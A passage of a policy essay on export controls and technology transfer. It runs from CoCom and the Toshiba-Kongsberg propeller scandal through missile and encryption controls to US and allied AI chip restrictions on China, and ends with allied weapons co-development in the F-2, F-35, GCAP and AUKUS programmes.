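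The embargo probably did more to limit use. A Soviet ministry that could not get a good computer from Soviet industry would have bought an American one if allowed. Supercomputers are the clearest case. American firms delivered the first commercial one in 1976, and only American firms and, later, a few Japanese ones could make them. The CIA did not expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, and it thought the lack of one would hold back Soviet work on missile defense.

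### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

The most famous breach of the embargo involved submarine propellers. A badly shaped propeller makes noise that carries far under water. John Walker, an American who sold naval secrets, told Moscow how easily the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by this noise. In 1980 a Soviet trade organization with KGB links looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers.

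It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a firm just over half owned by Toshiba. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine agreed in April 1981 to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could move along nine axes at once to shape a propeller thirty feet across. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled the machines and the software for designing propellers.

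CoCom barred exports of machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its four nine-axis machines were a simpler, two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controls were for the same simple model. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Kongsberg employees restored the equipment to its full capability once it reached the factory. No Japanese official compared the machines with the license. In 1984 Toshiba Machine delivered four smaller five-axis machines, worth about $10.7 million, after declaring them to be drilling machines. All eight machines went to Leningrad, where the nine-axis ones stood in the Baltic shipyard.

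Hitori Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, wrote to CoCom about the sale in December 1985. Japanese officials said he had first demanded money to keep quiet, while Pentagon officials said they had worked out from several clues that the sale had taken place. The public learned of it in 1987, and members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos on the Capitol lawn. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000.

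Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Norway asked other governments for help, but only West Germany's cooperated.

Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO specialists could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale and now had to be within 10. One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the US $25 to $30 billion to counter. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a good way to measure the damage.

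Kumagai himself doubted the story. The U.S. Air Force's *Technology Security* (1988), a collection of press articles, reprints a *Defense News* report of his argument. He argued that the first of four quieter Soviet submarine classes appeared in 1978, three years before the contract, and that two others, the Sierra and the Mike, were already at sea in 1983, too early to have propellers made on the new machines. He also calculated that the machines could make 48 propellers a year, so nearly half the Soviet fleet should have become quieter by 1987, but American data showed quieting in only about ten submarines of the newest classes.

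American officials replied that the submarines had gone quiet only after the Toshiba machines arrived. Toshiba said its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported, though the officials thought these were not good enough for the job. But the American navy's chief had remarked on the narrowing gap in June 1985, before anyone had reported the sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy*. The timing supports Kumagai's argument about the submarines already in service. The machines probably helped the Soviet navy make good propellers faster and in larger numbers, and refit older boats, but there is little public evidence that they were what first made Soviet submarines quiet.

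Congress responded in 1988 with a law that allowed the US to punish foreign firms for future breaches. Bown points out that harsher penalties for selling a listed product make allies less willing to add products to the list. CoCom never had to test this, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the members disbanded the committee in 1994.

### Rockets

In 1987 the US and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which now has 35 members. They agreed to refuse by default to export any rocket or drone able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, and to decide on components case by case. Like CoCom, the regime has no treaty or inspectors, but it aims to limit the spread of missiles to anyone, while CoCom targeted one hostile bloc.

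The Missile Technology Control Regime's best-known success is the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi backing and with parts and engineers from European firms. The regime's members pressured the suppliers, the project ran short of parts and money, and Argentina gave it up in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. South Africa also abandoned its large rockets before joining. The regime was only part of the reason for these decisions, because both countries had new leaders who wanted good relations with Washington, and Argentina was nearly broke.

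India's experience shows that denying technology can delay a determined and capable state. In 1991 India agreed to buy rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen from a Russian company, along with the technology to make them. Under American pressure, Russia agreed in 1993 to deliver finished engines but not the technology. India began flying the Russian engines in 2001 and first flew its own successfully in January 2014. India took two decades to replace the know-how, though some of that time reflects tight budgets and an engineering problem that is hard for anyone. The delay affected India's satellite launchers, but its ballistic missiles, which mostly burned solid fuel, went ahead.

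The regime was least effective against buyers who had a supplier outside it. North Korea copied Soviet Scud missiles it had obtained from Egypt, and it sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. Iran and Pakistan then built their own versions of a larger North Korean missile.

### A regime that includes its target

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia, and still needs unanimity to change its control lists. CoCom members could block each other's sales, but Wassenaar members each decide for themselves what to license. Bown judges Wassenaar weaker than CoCom and poorly suited to current problems.

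Requiring unanimity caused trouble in CoCom even though its members agreed on the enemy. The Wassenaar Arrangement also requires it, which gives a veto to Russia, now a target of many of the controls. Russia has held up many proposed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the US and several others have therefore adopted closely matching national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for the Arrangement.

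Members can also take years to write an agreed control into national law. In 2013 they decided to control software for breaking into computers. When the US published a draft rule in 2015, security researchers protested that it would cover the tools they used to find and report flaws. The members renegotiated the wording, and the US put its rule in place only in 2021.

### Encryption that anyone could copy

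In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took about eight days on borrowed computers to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape.

Meanwhile, strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon left the country over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition back into a working program. American software firms complained that the export rules were driving customers to foreign competitors,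 and by 2000 Washington had removed most of the rules. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual conclusion that export controls have trouble containing software that people can copy for almost nothing.

Export controls on encryption left many ordinary foreign users with weak protection for years, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Governments and criminal groups that cared about secrecy could get the strong version, so the controls had the most effect on the people they were least meant for. Some web servers still accepted the weak export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

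### When joint denial worked

The number of independent suppliers explains much of why some embargoes worked and others failed. The Soviet Union could not buy a supercomputer because only a handful of firms, in two allied countries, made them. It could buy pipe because Britain, Italy and Japan were willing to sell it. One willing outsider can be enough to break an embargo, as North Korea was for missiles. Suppliers in friendly countries can also break one, as French firms did with metal presses.

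An embargo also works for longer when the good is hard to copy, but how hard it is depends on who is copying. Soviet engineers had IBM's documents and still fell further behind, and at Yerevan they failed even with a whole factory. A country with better materials, more engineers and competing firms would have got much more out of the same plant. The Soviet case therefore probably makes embargoes look more effective than they would be against a stronger industrial rival, which matters for today's controls on AI chips. Open-weight models are more like encryption, which needed no factory, except that they depend on the hardware they run on.

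Finally, allies have to agree on the threat when they enforce the list as well as when they write it. CoCom's list was longest during the Korean War, when members agreed on the threat and depended on American aid. Japan and Norway accepted the ban on advanced machine tools but failed to check what their own firms were shipping. After the scandal, Japan promised to increase its export-control inspectors from 34 to 80.

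## Have allied chip controls slowed China's AI?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from buying the best AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls have no equivalent of CoCom, where every member had a vote on a common list, so Washington writes its own rules and then presses its allies to adopt similar ones.

### One chip, five countries

American companies, above all Nvidia and AMD, dominate AI chip design. Taiwan's TSMC then builds the chips on silicon wafers in dozens of layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the material beneath. Japanese firms supply most of the chemicals and many of the machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes the projectors, called lithography machines. Only ASML sells the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light with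 a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light. The better DUV machines, known as immersion machines, shine the light through a film of water to sharpen the pattern. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times, but that takes longer and spoils more chips.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to it and feed it data. Most of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. According to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, it determines how much of a model one chip can hold before developers have to split the model across several. The institute counts more than fifty points in the supply chain where a single region has over 65 percent of the world market.

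According to *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026), American chipmakers buy 95 percent of their equipment and materials, about $27 billion a year, from companies based in the US, Europe or Japan. So the US needs its allies both to make chips and to withhold the tools from China. If American toolmakers stop selling to a Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron can take many of the orders, much as Japanese and British firms kept selling pipe to the Soviet Union in 1962. Unlike in 1962, Washington now claims the right, under the foreign direct product rule, to require licenses for goods made abroad with American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some, so the claim is broad, and allies resent it.

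### Getting the allies to follow

The rules of October 7, 2022 barred the sale to China of AI chips above set performance levels and of equipment for advanced chip factories. They also barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the same computing power as its best chip but slower links to other chips, putting it just inside the limits. Chinese companies could buy it legally until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023.

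Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of their own chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Japan's licensing rules, covering 23 kinds of equipment, took effect in July, and the Dutch rules for the better immersion DUV machines followed in September, eleven months after the American controls. Chinese factories stocked up in the interval, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. In December 2024 the US added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which affected the Korean suppliers.

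The Elcano Royal Institute says that Taiwan and South Korea, like the Dutch and Japanese, accepted a large share of Washington's conditions, and that Korean firms also held back upgrades to their plants in China. But restricted chips still leaked to China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that companies fronting for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC. Huawei's 910C chip joins two such dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips. As with the propeller machines in Leningrad, the supplier's government had accepted the ban but did not catch the breach in time. Toshiba Machine, however, knew who its customer was and lied about the machines, while the front companies hid the real customer from TSMC.

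### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended controls aimed at China to most of the world. The rule capped chip exports to each country that was neither embargoed nor one of eighteen favored allies. Each cap was equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, and a government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Approved companies from the favored countries could build data centers elsewhere, but could put no more than 7 percent of their compute in any one capped country.

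The favored group did not match any defense alliance. It included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the US. Yet 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, fell under the caps. A country's place in the chip supply chain and Washington's trust in its customs officers seem to have mattered more than a mutual-defense pledge.

The rule also required a license to send the weights of closed models above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold outside the favored group. It did not cover open-weight models or hosted access, and it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because restricting such a model would achieve little when a better one was freely available.

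Anthropic's account of its training suggests that the threshold would have missed much of the frontier within two years. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Faster algorithms explain how models could advance the frontier with less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed level of capability halves every eight months, the estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, then a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in January 2025 would take about a seventh of that by December 2026. A regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more and more old and unremarkable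 models that used a lot of compute. When Washington restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, its order covered the company's most advanced models and did not depend on a compute count.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations. It did not remove most of the rule, including the category for model weights, until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the replacement rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

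### What China may buy

American policy on direct chip sales to China has changed several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the administration halted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent tariff. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

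The Elcano Royal Institute reads US policy on chip sales to China as a "moving gap". Early in the Biden years, Washington wanted to stay four or five years ahead of China in chips, and the institute now puts the gap at six to eighteen months. China may now buy a generation of chips once the US has moved on to a better one, and the revenue helps Nvidia pay for the next. The institute also thinks the decision to allow these sales was a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It rejects the argument that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia's software, because Chinese developers already design their systems to run on several kinds of chip.

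In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published license records for AI chip exports to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports applications to send 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

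Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than Washington approved. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips*, reports that the records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). This is partly because Beijing now limits imports itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing decides on H200 purchases case by case and that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. For much of 2026, then, Beijing's import policy seems to have limited H200 sales more than Washington's export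 policy did.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, especially in Malaysian and Singaporean data centers. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s, and counts linked data centers together. Any frontier training run needs far more than this threshold. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

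The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract, so its reach depends on what exporters know and what the bureau can find out. The bureau presents the rule as closing a loophole, so that remote use faces the same limits as shipment (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many purchases by American-owned companies there. A Singaporean cloud company may therefore need a license for chips that an American-owned competitor in Singapore can import without one, as long as it reports them.

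### The quarrel with the Dutch

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would push the allies to go further by covering immersion DUV machines and the servicing of machines that ASML and others have already delivered, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). ASML cannot take back machines already in China, but they need spare parts and visits from engineers, and their output would probably decline without that support.

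The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports the Dutch government's view that partners should not treat each other this way. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that his country "will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). His immediate worry was that the bill's supporters had tied it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner also objected, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash* (2026). Xinhua and the People's Daily are Chinese state media with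 an interest in the dispute, but the ministers made these statements in public. The vote may slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

The Dutch already restrict exports of the better immersion lithography machines, so the argument is more about who decides on controls for China than about whether to have them. That makes it milder than the CoCom disputes of the 1950s. It could still do harm, because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and employs the officials who know the company's business. An ally forced to adopt a rule will probably do only what it requires and put less effort into finding breaches.

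### How much compute China has

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the US had acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 10 percent of the compute but 18 percent of the chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Its average chip is therefore only a little over half as powerful as the world average. Epoch AI relies largely on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. This method probably works better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's.

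A Chinese estimate puts China's share much higher. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering estimated that China has 21 percent of world computing capacity and the US has 46 percent, and projected that China's share would reach 30 percent by 2030 (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's figures cover all computing, including many ordinary servers that nobody would use to train a frontier model, so Epoch AI's US-to-China ratio of about seven to one is a better guide to frontier AI than Wu's ratio of about two to one.

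China's own chip production is harder to estimate. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The 910C has roughly three-quarters of an H200's raw computing power. If Huawei kept to that plan, the H200s and similar chips that Washington approved in six months would provide more computing power than a full year's output of the 910C. According to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026), Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

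Smuggling adds to this total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Some of it may have other causes, because customs offices often classify the same goods differently or disagree about the origin of shipments that passed through a third port. The figure also excludes chips smuggled by other routes. The Center for a New American Security, another American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A 100,000-chip cluster costs roughly $3 billion at the low end, so smuggling could equip one or two serious Chinese developers, but it could not close a national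 gap of seven to one.

### A gap, or a push toward self-sufficiency?

Some of that gap would exist without controls. American companies are spending on data centers at a rate that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares to the Manhattan and Apollo projects at their peaks, and Chinese companies have less money. The best available baseline for China's share without controls is Nvidia's 2023 statement that China and a few smaller restricted markets had brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. If China had kept a share of about 20 percent, it would now have twice the compute that Epoch AI estimates it has. The controls have probably reduced China's compute by no more than half, because American demand has grown so quickly since 2023 that China's share would have fallen somewhat anyway.

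As a rough guess, allied chip controls have set Chinese developers back by three to eight months at any given level of capability. The compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, so a developer with half as many chips can reach it eight months later. If its stock of chips also doubles every year, the delay shrinks to about five months. Even if a company short of chips trains a good model, it may be unable to serve it to hundreds of millions of people, and better training methods don't remove that shortage.

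An Epoch AI essay published in April considers whether Chinese developers could make up for having less compute by being cleverer. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. New algorithms help both sides, but finding them takes experiments, which use most of a laboratory's compute, and richer developers can afford more of these. Ideas also leak in both directions. Distillation does favor the follower, though Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. Epoch AI forecasts that the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and that it is much harder to predict after that.

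Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that controls are leaky, that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, and that Chinese developers adapt to scarcity. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model in January 2025 at a fraction of its American competitors' cost. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek trained on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit just inside the 2022 limits. Its success reflects a badly drawn rule more than developers' ability to do without good chips. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that the chip ban was a bigger problem for it than money. Kaplan's statement supports the Chatham House argument better, since he credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important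 resource" for AI research, and both claims can be true if finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute.

The case that the controls hastened Chinese self-sufficiency is strongest on the demand side. China's government had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund in 2014 and set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency a year later, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was already making fairly advanced chips by mid-2022. But Beijing could not persuade Chinese AI companies to buy local chips when Nvidia's were better. The controls, and then the reversals over the H20, led them to switch. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95 percent to zero. He had strong reason to exaggerate, but James reports that domestic chips have since taken over the market, and Beijing's import limits now protect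 them.

The limits on chip sales give Huawei customers that the limits on equipment and memory keep it from supplying. SMIC still has no extreme ultraviolet machines, and Huawei has had trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory. If the equipment and memory limits fail, the limits on chip sales will have built up a competitor. The equipment and memory limits also depend far more on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which is a good reason for Washington to avoid disputes with them over which government issues export licenses.

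### What Pax Silica adds

Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition that Washington launched in December 2025, looks at first like the missing committee. According to ITIF, it began with seven signatories (the US, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and later grew to 25. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, committing it to work with global partners on AI and supply-chain security (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

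Members promise to cooperate along the whole supply chain, from minerals to data centers, and to reduce their dependence on vulnerable suppliers. Much of this concerns China, which mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90 percent, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. China also restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023. The declaration is not binding. The institute points out that it creates no new instruments and changes no existing agreement, so export controls remain in national law. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, signed by 35 countries, is about expanding access to AI and building the infrastructure for it.

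Neither document transfers model weights or training know-how. Pax Silica could spread production of some inputs if members invest in refineries and factories outside China, but an Australian mine or a Japanese chemicals plant would be no closer to building a frontier model as a result. The Elcano Royal Institute expects the US to resist the rise of any new ASML or TSMC outside US influence. It also interpreted the short original membership list as a deliberate division between allies, who help build the technology, and clients, who may only buy it on Washington's terms. That division is harder to see now that there are 25 members.

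Membership has not exempted members from American controls. Congress considered a bill aimed at the EU's most important chip company despite the EU's signature. Singapore was one of the original seven members, and eleven months later it was on the list of countries that need a license for advanced chips.

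## Does building weapons together pass on the ability to make them?

Pax Silica involves little more than supply-chain cooperation among its members. Co-development is the most likely arrangement to pass on know-how, but even then the leading state usually withholds some of it.

### Why blueprints are not enough

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast tacit know-how with explicit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it. Tacit know-how passes mostly between people who work together.

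MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this to the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, using the historical record and designers' recollections. In The Independent, they retold the story of how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who later tried to build the bomb would have to partly reinvent it.

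Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The US stopped making it around 1989 and tried to start again in the 2000s, when few records survived and most of the staff had retired. The new batches failed. Engineers eventually worked out that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The original makers could not have written this down because they had not known the impurity was important.

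In a 1960s experiment, however, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information alone. In under three years they had a design that the laboratory thought would work. But they never had to build it, and tacit skill probably matters most in making things.

An ally can also fail to use a technology it already has. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz writes that a military's "adoption capacity", its ability to take up a new way of fighting, depends on the cost of each unit and how much the military has to reorganize. Aircraft carriers require so much money and reorganization that few navies have run them well. Hosted access removes most of the up-front cost of using an AI model, but officers still have to change how they plan, buy and train.

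The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that NATO and Five Eyes allies lacked American resources, experience and scale, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). His office is helping them avoid mistakes the Pentagon made. The Next Web points out that allies who learn from the Pentagon will probably end up with the same suppliers and technical choices. It also cites Ukraine, which has had good results from cheap autonomous systems that it changes every few weeks, as a sign that adopting AI well does not always require a budget as large as America's.

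Rivals who try to copy a weapon face a similar difficulty. Contrary to many theorists, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that latecomers could more or less catch up cheaply by borrowing the leader's research a century ago but no longer can, because weapons have become vastly more complex. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, although Chinese hackers had stolen files on American stealth aircraft. Software is a large part of the difference. By a Pentagon count, it performed about 8 percent of a fighter's functions in 1960 and 80 percent of the F-22's.

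China has since built several hundred J-20s and now fits them with Chinese engines, so the article's description of China as a struggling imitator is dated. Its claim that imitation is slow and expensive has held up better.

The theory explains the spread of AI models less well. Chinese developers trail American ones by months, compared with the twelve years between the two fighters. AI laboratories use similar chips and published methods, their researchers change employers, and a lagging developer can distill a leader's model. Either training a model seems to require less tacit know-how than building a stealth fighter, or that know-how seems to have more ways to spread. Gilli and Gilli's argument fits better the military systems that engineers build around a model, which have to work with particular radars, radios and weapons.

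### Japan's F-2: skills in both directions

In the mid-1980s Japan wanted to design its own fighter. The United States had a large trade deficit with Japan and did not want to lose a customer, so it pressed Japan to start from an American aircraft. In 1987 Japan agreed to develop an enlarged F-16, first called the FS-X and later the F-2.

Members of Congress feared that Japanese companies would learn enough to compete with Boeing. In 1989 the Bush administration reopened the terms, secured about 40 percent of the work for American firms, and refused to hand over the source code for the flight-control computer. The F-16 is unstable by design and cannot fly without that software, so Japanese engineers had to write their own.

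Japan also had technology that the Americans wanted. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries knew how to bake the skin and inner structure of a carbon-fiber wing together as one piece, and the American F-16 plant in Texas built some of the F-2's wings this way. Mitsubishi Electric supplied a radar that steers its beam electronically, using an antenna made of many small transmitters, and the F-2 became one of the first fighters to carry this type of radar.

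The F-2 first flew in 1995 and entered service in 2000. Japan bought 94, far fewer than planned, at several times the price of an F-16. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 1995 that the project was improving Japan's aerospace capabilities. Japan flew a stealth demonstrator of its own design in 2016, which suggests that the skills lasted. But Congress's fear about Boeing proved wrong. Mitsubishi canceled its small airliner in 2023 after years of failing to get it certified as safe, a task for which building fighters is little preparation.

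The F-2 fighter is the best evidence that co-development can pass on the ability to produce weapons, but Japan already had advanced materials, electronics and a plan to build a fighter alone. Japan also learned some of its hardest lessons from the part the US withheld.

### The F-35: parts without the code

Eight countries joined the US in developing the F-35. Britain, the only top-tier partner, put in about $2 billion, and British firms make roughly 15 percent of every aircraft by value, including the rear fuselage. The other partners also make parts, largely to designs that Lockheed Martin controls.

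None of America's partners in the F-35 program has the source code for the software that runs the aircraft and merges the data from its sensors. An American official confirmed in 2009 that no country would get it. At a base in Florida, Australian and British staff prepare the data files that describe which radars and missiles an F-35 is likely to meet, so they can update what the aircraft looks for but cannot change how it works. Britain has waited years for the F-35 to carry two of its newer missiles, and its National Audit Office reported in 2025 that the missiles would not be ready for use on the aircraft until the early 2030s.

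Turkish firms kept their factories and their skill at machining parts after the US expelled Turkey from the F-35 program, but they could not make the jet. Turkey had planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 parts. The US expelled it in July 2019, days after a Russian air-defense system arrived in Ankara. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and never brought a jet home. The Pentagon spent around half a billion dollars moving the work to other suppliers. Turkey's own fighter, the Kaan, first flew in 2024 with American engines, which the US has to approve for export.

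The F-35 program therefore spread use of the aircraft widely but its production hardly at all, and it left the US able to put pressure on any partner by withholding spare parts and software updates. The Pentagon denies that the aircraft has a "kill switch", but an American president would not need one to apply that pressure. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, describes the bargain as giving up sovereignty in exchange for the most advanced technology. He argues that Britain could develop its own AI without losing its autonomy or its alliance with Washington.

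### GCAP: paying for control

Britain and Italy, both F-35 partners, and Japan, an F-35 customer, agreed in December 2022 to build their next fighter together. The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) aims to have it in service in 2035. Japan had considered proposals from Lockheed Martin, but its defense ministry wanted to be able to modify and upgrade the new aircraft whenever it chose. Britain and Italy had similar reasons. Companies from the three countries own equal shares in the business that will design the fighter.

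The partners in GCAP hold equal shares but still disagree about how much technology to share. Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, complained in April 2025 that Britain was not fully sharing technology with its partners. Each government wants to protect its own leading defense company, a common weakness of programs among equals. GCAP should still pass on more know-how than the F-35 program did, because no partner can finish the aircraft without the others. The states that stand to learn most are those that already know a good deal, as was true when the United States shared nuclear secrets after 1958.

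### What AUKUS has shared

AUKUS, the 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the US, has two parts. Pillar I is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI, and grew from four areas of work to eight in 2022.

Before 2024, an American company needed a license for most exports of weapons or weapons know-how, even to Britain or Australia. Since September 2024, approved organizations in the three countries have been able to trade most defense goods and technical data without one. The US Department of State's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), reports more than 700 approved British and Australian organizations. The department also checked three months of license requests for the two countries and judged that about 18 percent involved items on a list that the exemption does not cover. It processed those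 requests in an average of 16.6 days.

The 18 percent figure measures how much the list covers, not how much trade now moves without a license, since a firm that uses the exemption files no request. It also does not weight requests by importance. According to *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the excluded items include classified payloads for undersea drones, which the three countries have since chosen to develop together. The ministers promised in May 2026 to shorten the list but had not yet changed it when the firm wrote.

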